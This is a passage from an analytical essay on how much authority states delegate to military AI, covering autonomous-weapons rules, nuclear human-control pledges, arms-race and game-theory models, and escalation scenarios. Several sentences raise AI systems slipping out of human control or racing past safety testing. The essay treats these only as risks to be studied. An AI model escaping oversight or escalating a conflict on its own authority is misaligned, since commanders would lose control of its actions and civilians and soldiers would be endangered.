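At a hundred targets a day, one officer working an eight-hour shift would have less than five minutes for each target, but ten officers sharing the work would have 48 minutes. The rate alone therefore can't show whether the checks were careless, and the charge depends on +972's reporting about what the officers did. If that reporting is right, Lavender is the closest documented case to delegation by habit.

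In the war in Ukraine, both sides use AI to process data and select targets. Yuriy Myronenko, a former Ukrainian deputy defence minister, told the BBC that AI analysed more than 50,000 front-line video streams a month, identified targets and put them on a map. His account does not cover the decision to strike those targets.

### Weapons that choose their own targets

The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* cites an estimate that drones cause about 70 per cent of Russian casualties in Ukraine. That figure includes drones that a pilot steers by remote control, and it does not separate drones by how much their software decides. Some drones carry software that keeps tracking a target the pilot has picked if jamming cuts the radio link, which gives the software far less authority than letting it search an area and pick a vehicle without the pilot.

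The main American rules are in the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *"Autonomy in weapon systems"*, which dates from 2012. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Such weapons must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

This policy does not require a human in the loop. A commander could exercise judgement by choosing the area, the hours and the type of target, then let the weapon fire without further approval. Senior officials must review an autonomous weapon before development and again before deployment, unless it is exempt, as some missile defences are. When the Pentagon revised the policy in January 2023, Michael Horowitz, the official responsible for it, said that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular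 weapon system", as Breaking Defense (2023) reported.

Another revision is overdue. On 5 June 2026 Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that gave the secretary of defense 90 days to update the directive and required yearly reviews after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. The deadline was 3 September, but no new text appears to have come out by early December, so the 2023 version still seems to be in force.

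Tan (2026) points out in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that there is no agreed definition of "autonomous weapon", which makes the drafters' work harder. CSIS wants the Pentagon to treat the kill chain, the whole sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right.

CSIS has identified a real gap in the present rules, which call for a senior review of a missile that picks out warships by itself but not of software that picks targets for an officer. If the software sends the officer a hundred targets a day, and the officer orders ordinary missiles against all of them, the missiles don't count as autonomous and the software doesn't count as a weapon, even though it may have had just as much influence on who was hit. However, a definition wide enough to cover such software could also subject almost every military database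 to a weapons review.

The Pentagon is preparing to field many more such systems. On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer, to build and supply autonomous and robotic systems for all the services. MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command* reports that the command will probably not exist for another year. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the leaders of Project Agincourt, which is preparing the command, have since set near-term deadlines.

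### Cyber operations and China

Directive 3000.09 exempts cyber capabilities, so even its loose standard of human judgement does not apply to an AI that breaks into an enemy's network. Harris and Cho note that national security agencies have reportedly used Claude for cyber operations. The public does not know whether Claude found weaknesses for people to exploit or took action itself, which differ as much as proposing a target and firing at it.

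The US government takes AI's ability to find and exploit software flaws seriously. In April 2026 Anthropic limited its Mythos Preview model to about 50 partners because the model was so good at this. Michael, while still excluding the company from military work, called Mythos "a separate national security moment". On 12 June the Commerce Department used export law to bar foreign nationals from two later models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic switched both off for all its customers until the department lifted the restriction on 30 June.

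China's forces are harder to assess. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) states that the American, Chinese and Russian militaries are racing to put AI into conventional forces and nuclear command. The claim is plausible, but the association campaigns for limits on these systems, and the editorial gives no details of Chinese systems.

A Chinese government white paper of November 2025 calls for people to take "the ultimate responsibility" and for all relevant weapon systems to remain under human control. This is a statement of principle that doesn't specify whether a Chinese officer approves each target, a group of targets or only the mission. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms control official, calls the way each country integrates AI into its forces "a well-kept secret." State B in the strait would therefore have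 to guess how much State A had delegated to AI, and could easily overestimate it.

### Nuclear weapons

The United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan have all said in some form that people will keep control of nuclear use. Of the nuclear-armed states, only Israel and North Korea are missing from this list. SIPRI counts only explicit statements, so its figure is lower, at just over half of nuclear-armed states. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects the statements, whose wording varies considerably.

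Britain promised in 2022 to maintain "human political control" of its weapons at all times. Russia told the 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that human judgement plays "a decisive role". It has opposed putting the term "meaningful human control" into international agreements, because international law does not define it. India's foreign secretary said in February 2026 that decisions on nuclear weapons would stay under human control. Pakistan supports the principle and urges all nuclear-armed states to endorse it, which is a weaker commitment than a promise about its own forces.

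The American pledge covers more than the launch itself. In 2022 the Biden administration promised to keep a human in the loop "for all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use. If an AI assessed a missile warning and sent its assessment to the president with no analyst involved, that could break the American promise but not India's.

The Trump administration restated the pledge in May 2026, but the new wording calls for a human in the loop "for informing and executing" those decisions. Read literally, the older text requires a person at every critical step, while the newer one might require only a person somewhere in the process. The drafters may just have wanted a shorter sentence. Other governments cannot tell whether the requirement was meant to change, because there are no agreed definitions, a problem SIPRI also criticizes.

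Chris McGuire, a former US official, told ChinaTalk that when he proposed the American pledge at the White House in 2021, people from the Defense Department found it odd and asked why anyone would let AI decide to use nuclear weapons. He thinks AI belongs throughout nuclear command and control, especially in early warning, as long as the president decides whether to use the weapons.

The United States is moving roughly in this direction as it modernises the system. Existing early-warning systems detect and track launches semi-automatically, and human operators interpret the results. In 2024 the arms company Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is a missile. In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans for AI that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence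 and find connections that analysts might miss, Agahi reports.

A good filter could help a great deal. In the invented warning system from the discussion of *WarGames*, about 9 per cent of alarms are real. If software removes nine in ten of the false alarms and keeps every real one, that share rises to about 50 per cent. Officers then see far fewer false alarms, but each one that gets through is harder to dismiss. A filter that also discards a few real alarms could cause officers to miss an attack. Agahi adds that software may correctly identify a launch but lack the political context to judge whether it is an attack.

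US Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, also uses AI. Its commander said in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission because they help analyse vast amounts of data, according to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). That description could cover maintenance records as well as target lists. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* that language models may shape the assessments and options that reach leaders even where people still make the decision.

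Historically, humans in the nuclear loop have checked the information from warning systems and dealt with technical faults, as well as deciding whether to launch, according to the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human “In the Loop”*. American officers did this checking and troubleshooting during the false alarms of 1979 and 1980. A state could hand all of that work to AI, leave the launch decision to its president, and still comply with most of the seven pledges as worded.

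Planning raises a similar problem after the president has decided. Vaddi imagines a president who approves "option 1A", an attack on an enemy's nuclear forces, after which autonomous systems already in the region find and strike the targets. Nobody would approve the individual strikes. Vaddi says no American nuclear delivery system has such autonomy now, but that it might be possible in about 30 years. McGuire would firmly rule out fully autonomous nuclear weapons for the foreseeable future. But he expects that once nuclear weapons have been launched, governments would delegate many decisions to AI, possibly including further nuclear use.

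## Does competition push states to give AI more authority?

Competition can push a state to let AI make more decisions, and the strength of that pressure depends mainly on what the state would do if it knew its rival was holding back. Robert Work, a former US deputy defense secretary, asked how the United States should respond if its competitors "go to Terminators" that decide badly but faster than people. If speed matters more than judgement in battle, a state that keeps people in charge will lose to one that doesn't, so it has to follow. It can wait if bad decisions do more harm than slow ones.

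### Is there an AI arms race?

Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon team behind the first American policy on autonomous weapons, thinks there is no AI arms race. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), he applies Michael Wallace's 1979 definition, which limits the term to rivals of roughly comparable strength whose military spending grows abnormally fast at the same time because of their rivalry rather than domestic politics. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, and growth during an arms race at more than 10 per cent and sometimes as much as 25.

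Scharre grants that the United States and China arguably meet the conditions about strength and rivalry, but he says their competition is not an arms race because military spending on AI is too small. An independent estimate put the Pentagon's spending on AI research and development at $5 billion in 2020, or about 0.7 per cent of its budget. He also argues that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, not a weapon, and that most private investment in it has nothing to do with arms. In October 2025 he told interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that AI's share of the Pentagon's budget was still only about 1 per cent. He called the rivalry an "adoption competition" and said the armed force that works out the best uses for AI will win, even if others had the technology first.

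A new technology can hardly ever pass Scharre's test. If an item makes up 0.7 per cent of a budget, doubling spending on it in a year would add only 0.7 percentage points to the budget's total growth. Two states could therefore respond to each other's every move in military AI for years without meeting Wallace's definition.

Cohen, in *The First International Crisis of Artificial Intelligence*, sees two races under way. China and the United States are competing to build AI that helps commanders make decisions. Those two and Russia are also competing to put AI into drones, submarines and other weapons, which is closer to a traditional arms race. Her evidence includes China's goal of leading the world in AI by 2030 and Vladimir Putin's 2017 remark that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. These statements show ambition, but they are poor evidence that any of the three countries is building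 faster because of the other two. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, more cautiously endorse an argument that military AI could set off arms races. They want researchers to develop the tools for arms control in time.

People who see a race have better evidence in the American budget plans for 2027 than they had in 2021. The Pentagon requested $1.5 trillion, $445 billion (44 per cent) more than the year before, MeriTalk reports. The request includes $58.5 billion for AI and joint command and control, 3.9 per cent of the total. Another $53.6 billion would go to autonomy, drones and supplying forces under attack, according to DefenseScoop (2026). The request for one office, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, rose from $225 million to $55 billion, nearly 250 times as much.

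Congress may not provide the money. The request depends on a separate $350 billion bill, and without it the total is about 9 per cent above the previous year's before adjusting for inflation, just under Wallace's threshold. MeriTalk's *House Panel Advances $1.1T FY 2027 Defense Spending Bill* reports that the House Appropriations Committee called the approach "risky and uncoordinated" and approved $1 billion for the autonomous warfare group. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends the largest regular annual defence budget in American history, adjusted for inflation, but notes that it comes to 3.22 per cent of national output, well below the Cold War average.

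Even a 44 per cent rise would not be enough to meet Wallace's definition, which requires at least two states whose spending jumps at the same time and because of each other. There is some evidence about American motives. The Pentagon's Emil Michael told senators in May 2026 that the directive on autonomous weapons "absolutely needs updating", according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. He cited the adversary's capabilities and, in part, the lessons of the war with Iran. This is unusually direct testimony that competition affects the rules on delegation, but an official who is asking for money has good reason to stress the rival. One of his examples, an interceptor in space that has to hit a Chinese hypersonic missile within 90 seconds of launch, would need automation because of the missile's speed, even if China had delegated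 nothing to AI.

The United States and China may well be in an arms race, if the term only means that rivals build up in response to each other, faster than they otherwise would. But whether the term fits matters little, because Scharre himself warns of an "arms race in speed", in which each state automates to keep up with the other until people can no longer follow the fighting and neither side has gained anything. He cites a precedent from the First World War, when Germany pursued chemical weapons partly because it feared French work on poison gas, and soldiers on both sides suffered without much military benefit to either.

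### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist, described how rivals' build-ups feed each other without setting any threshold for spending. In his equations, a state arms faster the more its rival has, and more slowly the more it already has itself, because arms are a burden. Let *x* be the arms of state A and *y* the arms of state B, its rival across the strait:

rate of change of *x* = *k* × *y* − *a* × *x* + *g*

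rate of change of *y* = *k* × *x* − *a* × *y* + *g*

The reaction rate *k* measures how strongly each state responds to the other's arms, and the burden rate *a* measures how much a state's existing arms slow its further arming. The grievance term *g* covers any reason a state would arm even if its rival had no arms, such as a quarrel over who polices the strait.

If both states start with no arms, a grievance of 1, a burden rate of 0.5 and a reaction rate of 0.4, each at first adds arms at a rate of 1 a year. When each has 5, the grievance adds 1, the rival's arms add 2 and the burden subtracts 2.5, so growth has slowed to 0.5 a year. When each has 10, the grievance adds 1, the rival's arms add 4 and the burden subtracts 5, so the build-up stops.

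With a reaction rate of 0.6, the arms buildup doesn't stop. When each state's arms level is 10, the rival's arms now contribute 6, so both arsenals still grow by 2 a year. At 20 each, they grow by 3 a year. In the equations this growth continues forever, but real states eventually run out of money, make a deal or fight.

Whenever *k* is below *a*, equal states settle at an arms level of *g* ÷ (*a* − *k*). With *a* = 0.5 and *g* = 1, a reaction rate *k* of 0.45 gives a level of 20, and 0.49 gives 100, so slightly more nervous governments can end up with far more arms. Removing the grievance *g* lowers the level at which a stable build-up ends, but it only slows a runaway race that has already begun.

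One calm state can be enough to prevent a runaway race. If A reacts at a rate of 0.6 but B at only 0.3, A settles at about 15.7 and B at about 11.4. When both states have the same burden rate, the race levels off if the product of their reaction rates is less than the burden rate squared. Here the product is 0.18 and the burden rate squared is 0.25. However, B stays permanently weaker than A, which a frightened government may refuse to accept.

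Richardson's equations fit delegation only loosely, because authority is not a stockpile. In his model, cost slows the arms race. A bigger fleet costs more, but an AI that takes over officers' work may save money, so cost could slow delegation only a little or not at all. The main restraint left would be the fear that the AI will fail or slip out of control. The model also assumes that each state knows exactly what the other has, while A can only guess how much B has delegated.

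### Would A delegate if B held back?

Richardson's states react without thinking ahead, whereas game theory models them as making choices. Suppose A and B each decide, without knowing the other's decision, whether to keep people in charge of their forces in the strait or to delegate to AI. The table gives made-up payoffs for two versions of this choice, with higher numbers for outcomes a state prefers.

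| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep people in charge | 3 each | 4 each |
| Only one delegates | 4 for that state, 0 for the other | 3 for that state, 0 for the other |
| Both delegate | 1 each | 1 each |

The games differ only in whether a state would rather delegate alone or share restraint with its rival. In the prisoner's dilemma, each state values the advantage of faster machines more than the safety of shared restraint. If B holds back, A gets 4 by delegating instead of 3. If B delegates, A gets 1 by delegating instead of 0. B has the same incentives, so both delegate and get 1 each, although both would have got 3 by holding back.

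In the assurance game, A would rather both states keep people in charge than be the only one to delegate to faster machines, perhaps because it doesn't trust the machines. It would delegate only out of fear that B will. Let *p* be A's estimate of the chance that B keeps people in charge. A's expected payoff is 4*p* if it does the same and 1 + 2*p* if it delegates, so it should keep people in charge if *p* is above one half.

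Better information can therefore change A's decision in the assurance game. At a *p* of 0.4, A expects 1.6 from holding back and 1.8 from delegating, so it delegates. If inspectors or intelligence reports raise *p* to 0.8, the figures become 3.2 and 2.6, and A holds back. In the prisoner's dilemma, delegating is worth 1 point more than holding back at every value of *p*, so A would delegate even with proof that B is holding back, because that would earn it the 4. A would hold back only if the payoffs changed, for example through a penalty of more than 1 point for delegating.

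That holds if the states choose once. If they choose repeatedly, each can threaten to delegate permanently as soon as it catches the other delegating. In the prisoner's dilemma, a state that delegates first then gets 4 once and 1 in every later round, instead of 3 in every round. With these numbers, a state gains nothing on average by delegating first if the chance of another round is at least one in three. But the threat works only if the states can detect delegation. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports a similar result for companies from a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh, in which two firms find it harder to keep to a safe pace when they can hide their capabilities.

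Work's question about the Terminators describes a prisoner's dilemma. Horowitz (2026) makes the best case for the assurance game in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*. He argues that armed forces want systems that work and leaders want to keep control of escalation, so both have strong reasons not to hand full control to a machine. The difficulty of validating AI is already a key obstacle to its adoption in the American military. Scharre adds that armed forces have not widely used the automatic modes of their missile defences in war.

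Horowitz expects nuclear-armed states to take fewer risks with AI the more confident they are that they could retaliate after a nuclear attack. In the assurance game, a secure retaliatory force raises a state's payoff when it is the only one to keep people in charge. If that payoff rises from 0 to 2, A does better by keeping people in charge whatever B does. A state that doubts its retaliatory force still faces the lower payoff, so it is more likely to delegate authority to AI.

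Horowitz concedes that there is too little evidence for an empirical test, and that Russia's plans for an uncrewed nuclear torpedo are a large exception to his claim about control. His account of hype is another problem for the optimistic view. He writes that people often overestimate how well a new technology works. Leaders act on the payoffs they believe in. If A's true payoff for delegating alone is 3 but its generals are convinced that it is 5, A will behave as if it were in a prisoner's dilemma. Nothing it learns about B's intentions will stop it from delegating, though tests of its own AI might.

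The effect of competition probably differs by function. Automatic fire helps a ship under missile attack so much that its navy will want it whatever the rival does. A president whose submarines are safely at sea gains very little by letting a machine launch their missiles. For most decisions between these extremes, such as which vessels to intercept or which targets to propose, competition may or may not push states to give AI more authority.

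An experiment with people gives some support to the idea that much depends on what the rival does. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 participants race in pairs. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved them 1 step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. Unsafe choices raised the player's own risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. After five rounds, each further round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The game resembles the model in *To regulate or not* (2019), where teams that ignore safety also move faster and bear the risk themselves.

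Fernández Domingos and Han's preregistered predictions failed. Participants chose unsafe development about as often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent as when it was 60 per cent, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. A later, exploratory analysis found that the odds of an unsafe choice were nearly twice as high after the rival had made one. The evidence for an effect of falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests, since the effect was barely significant in one version of the full analysis (*p* = 0.048) and not significant in another (*p* = 0.113).

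Copying the rival is sensible in both an assurance game and a repeated prisoner's dilemma, so the experiment isn't evidence for one over the other. Each player's risk also fell only on that player, whereas a war would hurt both sides. The players always saw what their rival had just done, but A and B would not.

### Racing to the precipice

States can also compete by putting AI into service sooner, with less testing. Scharre's example is the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. Under schedule pressure, its developers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition, and that condition later caused a crash that killed 19 people. The programme manager blamed a funding deadline, so the case is good evidence that rushed testing can kill people, but not that a foreign rival causes the rush.

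*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of this trade-off. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *µ* and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, calculated as capability minus safety level, wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70 per cent chance of working and a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

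A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival builds a working AI, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster. The parameter *µ* determines how much skill matters. When *µ* is low, teams differ little in skill and can gain a lot by cutting corners.

If two teams have an enmity of 1 and a *µ* of 2, and neither knows anyone's capability, including its own, both stay completely safe. A team that lowers its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by 0.005. Winning is worth 1, so this adds 0.005 to its expected payoff. But the team already had an even chance of winning, and when it would have won anyway, the risk of disaster is now 0.01 higher, which lowers its expected payoff by the same 0.005. Neither team gains by lowering its safety, so the risk of disaster is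 zero.

If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams skip precautions to make up for their weakness. With these numbers, a team's best safety level is half its capability, so a team with a capability of 1 takes only half the possible precautions. The more capable team wins, and its capability averages 4/3. Its safety therefore averages 2/3, and the risk of disaster is one in three.

If everyone knows everything, the leading team sets its safety level equal to its lead, so a lead of 0.3 gives a safety level of 0.3. The other team could then catch up only by dropping every precaution, which would make a disaster certain, so it doesn't try. A leader that is ahead by 1 or more can be completely safe. But two randomly chosen capabilities are often close together, and the average risk of disaster is 42 per cent.

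The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to this case and three others.

| Case | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1, *µ* = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5, *µ* = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1, *µ* = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5, *µ* = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

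Less enmity makes the race safer, and adding three teams makes it much more dangerous. More knowledge usually raises the risk, because closely matched teams learn that they are closely matched. In the bottom row, however, where enmity is low and cutting corners gives a large advantage, two teams that know each other's capabilities are safer than two that know only their own.

Enmity may be the most important number for the strait. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of an AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable to them, which in the model would mean an enmity close to 1. It also argues that racing promotes secrecy. Secrecy about how good each side's AI is would lower the risk in the top row from 42 to 33 per cent, but in the assurance game, secrecy about what the AI may decide would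 keep A from learning that B is holding back. A can tell B what its AI may decide without revealing how good the AI is.

Later work weakens the finding that knowledge is dangerous. In the 2013 model the higher score always wins, however small the lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck play a part. They add a number, *m*, for how decisive a lead is, and give state A this chance of winning, where *d* is A's lead in performance over B:

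1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*m* × *d*))

Here *e* is the mathematical constant, about 2.72, not enmity. If A leads by 0.5, its chance of winning is about 62 per cent when *m* is 1 and more than 99 per cent when *m* is 10. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety greatly improves a state's odds of winning. When states know each other's capabilities, those that are far apart take more care over safety and those that are close take less. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the first effect is larger unless the race is highly decisive, so the race is usually safer when states know each other's capabilities than when each knows only its own.

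Whether A and B should fear openness therefore depends on whether a small lead in military AI would decide a war. Putin's remark about ruling the world implies that it would. Scharre disputes this by comparison with tanks and aircraft, where using the machines best mattered more than having them first or having the best ones. Most technologies have followed Scharre's pattern. Putin's view depends on AI improving so quickly that a lead of months becomes overwhelming, which would be unprecedented.

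Emery-Xu and colleagues also cite the first atomic bomb. American scientists worried that a test might ignite the atmosphere, but their uncertainty about German progress gave them a reason not to delay. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one, which supports the idea that information can calm a race. However, the United States tested its bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany had surrendered, so a project begun out of fear of a rival can continue after the rival is defeated.

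In the 2013 model, only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, but in the strait, A and B would both put their systems into service, and either system could fire on a fishing boat. Emery-Xu and colleagues include the possibility that the loser's AI causes a disaster, and find that a race becomes more dangerous the more the loser's safety matters relative to the winner's. Their version seems more realistic for military AI.

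*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that if two states are only moderately hostile, or the one that is behind isn't very capable, the lagging state will not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise a related result: a wide gap in performance makes the race riskier when enmity is high and safer when it is low. A large lead for one state may therefore not prevent conflict between bitter enemies.

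*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* summarises two models from 2026 that concern companies more than states. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that splitting an industry into more competitors shifts its resources towards speed. Fudenberg and Koh find that firms that share the risk of a disaster can race forever if that risk is low, but not if it is high. The second result gives some hope because it suggests that competitors slow down when they believe the danger is serious. But officials who underestimate the danger would race as if it were low.

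In all of these models, making a system safer delays its deployment. That assumption is plausible for testing, which takes time. It is less clear for a military AI that might shoot at its own side. Commanders will hesitate to use a system they can't trust, so a safer one may enter service sooner.

### Do arms races lead to war?

Studies of whether past arms races led to war, reviewed by Emery-Xu and colleagues, have had mixed results. Richardson, and later Wallace, found that wars broke out more often after rapid build-ups. Horn (1987) found that short bursts of rapid arming did not raise the risk. Sample (1997) found that most arms races were associated with a higher chance of conflict, but not those that involved nuclear build-ups or those between bitter rivals.

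Even a strong correlation between arms races and war could mislead, because states also arm when they expect a war. In a hypothetical group of 200 pairs of rival states, half dispute a border. Of the 100 pairs with a border dispute, 80 are in an arms race and 20 aren't, and 40 per cent of each group go to war. Of the 100 pairs without one, 20 are in an arms race and 80 aren't, and 5 per cent of each group go to war. Racing makes no difference to the chance of war in either half. Yet overall, 33 of the 100 pairs that race go to war, compared with 12 of the 100 that don't. A researcher who ignored the border disputes would conclude that arms races nearly triple the risk of war.

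Researchers can control for hostility by comparing only pairs of states that are equally hostile, but this hides part of the effect of an arms race if racing itself makes states more hostile. Arms can also prevent a war by deterring an attacker, and wars that didn't happen are hard to count. A build-up can also provoke an attack by a rival that wants to stop it before it is complete.

Sample's exception for bitter rivals fits the idea that hostility causes both the arms and the wars, since a race would then add little to the danger between states already likely to fight. The exception for nuclear build-ups could mean that nuclear weapons deter war, or just that too few such races have occurred to reveal a pattern. Either way, the general correlation is weak evidence about the United States and China, which are serious rivals and both have nuclear weapons.

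These studies also measured arms and military spending, not how much authority machines had. A government could put an AI in command of its whole coastal defence without buying any more missiles, and its rivals could not detect the change from its budget.

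## How could AI authority turn a crisis into a war?

Suppose state A has delegated much of its coastal defence to an AI, and one of A's patrol boats collides with one of state B's in a strait. Even if neither government wants a war, the AI could push them towards one by reacting faster than anyone can intervene, by sending signals that B misreads, by making B afraid to wait, by misleading officers who trust it too much, or by attacking equipment that B needs to control its nuclear weapons. Researchers have run large experiments on how people use an AI's advice, but for the other risks they rely mostly on theory, analogy and a few small wargames.

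### Machines that react to each other

Suppose two countries each use an AI that answers every hostile act with 1.2 times as much force as the other side just used. After ten moves, the force is about six times what it was at the start. If each AI used 0.8 times as much instead, the force would fall to about a tenth. The rule determines whether the dispute grows, but people can change it in time only if the moves are slow enough. Officers who take an hour over each move leave their governments ten hours to telephone each other over ten moves, while machines that take five seconds leave them less than a minute.

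The usual analogy is the "flash crash" on the American stock market on 6 May 2010. An investment firm's automated program started selling 75,000 futures contracts on a share index, worth about $4.1 billion. It set its pace by the volume of trading, regardless of price. High-frequency trading firms bought some of the contracts and began passing them back and forth. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The heavy trading made the program sell faster. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index was nearly 1,000 points, or about 9 per cent, below the previous day's close. An exchange then automatically paused trading in the contracts for five seconds, and prices began to recover.

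As in the strait, nobody in the market wanted the result, and each program followed a rule that looked sensible by itself. But a war looks harder to stop and reverse than the crash. A stock exchange stands between all the traders and can halt them, and the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades afterwards. Nobody can pause two navies or undo the sinking of a ship. However, most military moves are far slower than trades, since ships take hours to move and missiles take minutes to arrive. The analogy therefore fits cyber operations and missile defence better than fleet movements.

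*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020) provides more direct evidence from a wargame run for RAND, in which the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. One game can show that this is possible but not how often it would happen, and Wong and colleagues recommend wargaming more scenarios.

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, by Benjamin Jensen, Yasir Atalan and Jose Macias, objects that nobody has properly tested the claim that AI will cause "flash wars". It argues that an algorithm trained on past crises would rate war as unlikely, because wars are rare, and that no senior leader would hand every decision in a crisis to AI. The argument about rarity applies only to an AI that forecasts. An AI that matches its rival's last move can escalate without predicting a war, and one trained on simulated battles would have learned from data in which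 war is common. CSIS is probably right about senior leaders, but a ship's automatic defences can fire without a decision from them.

### Misread signals

The three causes of inadvertent escalation mentioned earlier (the security dilemma, offensive military doctrine and the confusion of war) come from the political scientist Barry Posen, who studied how a conventional war could turn nuclear without either side planning it. *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines* (Johnson, 2021) applies all three to AI.

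After the collision, A's AI sends a dozen unarmed drones to watch B's main port. A only wants to know whether B is preparing to retaliate, but the same drones could be searching for targets. B cannot tell the difference, so A's precaution makes B less safe. B's staff are also sorting through hundreds of conflicting reports, some of them fake, and have lost contact with two of their own boats. This confusion makes a surprise attack seem more likely. B's war plan requires its forces to hit A's airfields before A can use them, so its officers look for early signs of an attack and treat the drones as one. B fires first, and A, which thought it was only watching, considers the attack unprovoked.

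Rivals can misread each other even when they see the same events. The Cold War strategist Herman Kahn described escalation as a ladder with 44 rungs, and Johnson argues that AI adds new rungs that the two sides may place differently. One side might see disabling a radar by cyberattack as milder than shooting down a drone, while the other might see it as the start of a war.

Johnson finds that Chinese analysts tend to overestimate American military AI, often because they cite outdated or inaccurate projections. He also draws on prospect theory, the psychological theory that people take more risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain. If B thinks it is about to lose waters it already owns, it may risk more than A expects. A claims the same waters, so it may also think it is about to lose them.

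Johnson shows how the mechanism could work but doesn't measure how likely it is. One of his examples, the false missile alert sent to mobile phones in Hawaii in 2018, caused public confusion but no military response. He acknowledges that nobody has tested how AI-driven disinformation would affect a nuclear crisis.

CSIS tested part of the theory in early 2023 on 29 people, each with at least ten years' experience in national security. They played Green State, which had to protect its small ally, Orange State, from Purple State. Green and Purple both had nuclear weapons and could retaliate after a nuclear attack. Purple followed a script that escalated regardless of what the players did. Purple began with a confrontation, then fired missiles at two bases in Orange State, killing four Green advisers, and finally attacked targets across the region, including Green's early-warning radars. CSIS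 randomly assigned the players to two groups. It gave one group an estimate of Purple's AI capabilities and told the other that these were unknown.

The groups behaved alike in most respects. They chose similar mixes of diplomacy, economic pressure and force, their first responses were about equally severe on average, and they gave similar estimates of the nuclear risk. But when Purple attacked across the region, the players who did not know about its AI chose a more aggressive conventional response. They argued that striking hard would make up for what they did not know and end the crisis. In the first round, 60 per cent of their choices had been moderately severe, compared with 36 per cent in the other group, which chose the mildest options more often.

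The experiment cannot support CSIS's claim that its results contradict the view that AI is inherently escalatory. Both groups faced a rival with AI, so the experiment only compared players who knew about the AI with players who did not, and no player handed a decision to a machine. The groups were also tiny. If a quarter of one group chose an aggressive option, roughly three-quarters of the other would have to choose it for a study of this size to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The one statistically significant result is weak evidence, because CSIS reports about six comparisons, and six independent tests would produce at least one such result about 26 per cent of the time even if knowing about the AI had no effect. CSIS accepts that it needs more players, as well as groups that face different levels of AI, including none.

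### Fear of being struck first

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling imagined a householder who goes downstairs with a gun at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave. But either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other thinks *he* is about to. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

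A state that fears attack can do better by striking first if it thinks an attack is likely enough. Suppose B would suffer 100 units of damage if A struck first, 60 if B struck first and A retaliated with whatever survived, and none if neither attacked. If *p* is B's estimate of the chance that A will attack, B can expect average damage of 100 × *p* from waiting, so it does better by striking first when *p* is above 60 per cent. If B gets an AI that finds most of A's launchers, A can retaliate less, and the damage to B from striking first might fall to 30. B would then do better by striking first when *p* is above 30 per cent.

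In general, the threshold is the loss from striking first divided by the loss from being struck first. Some uses of AI raise it and others lower it, as in these made-up examples.

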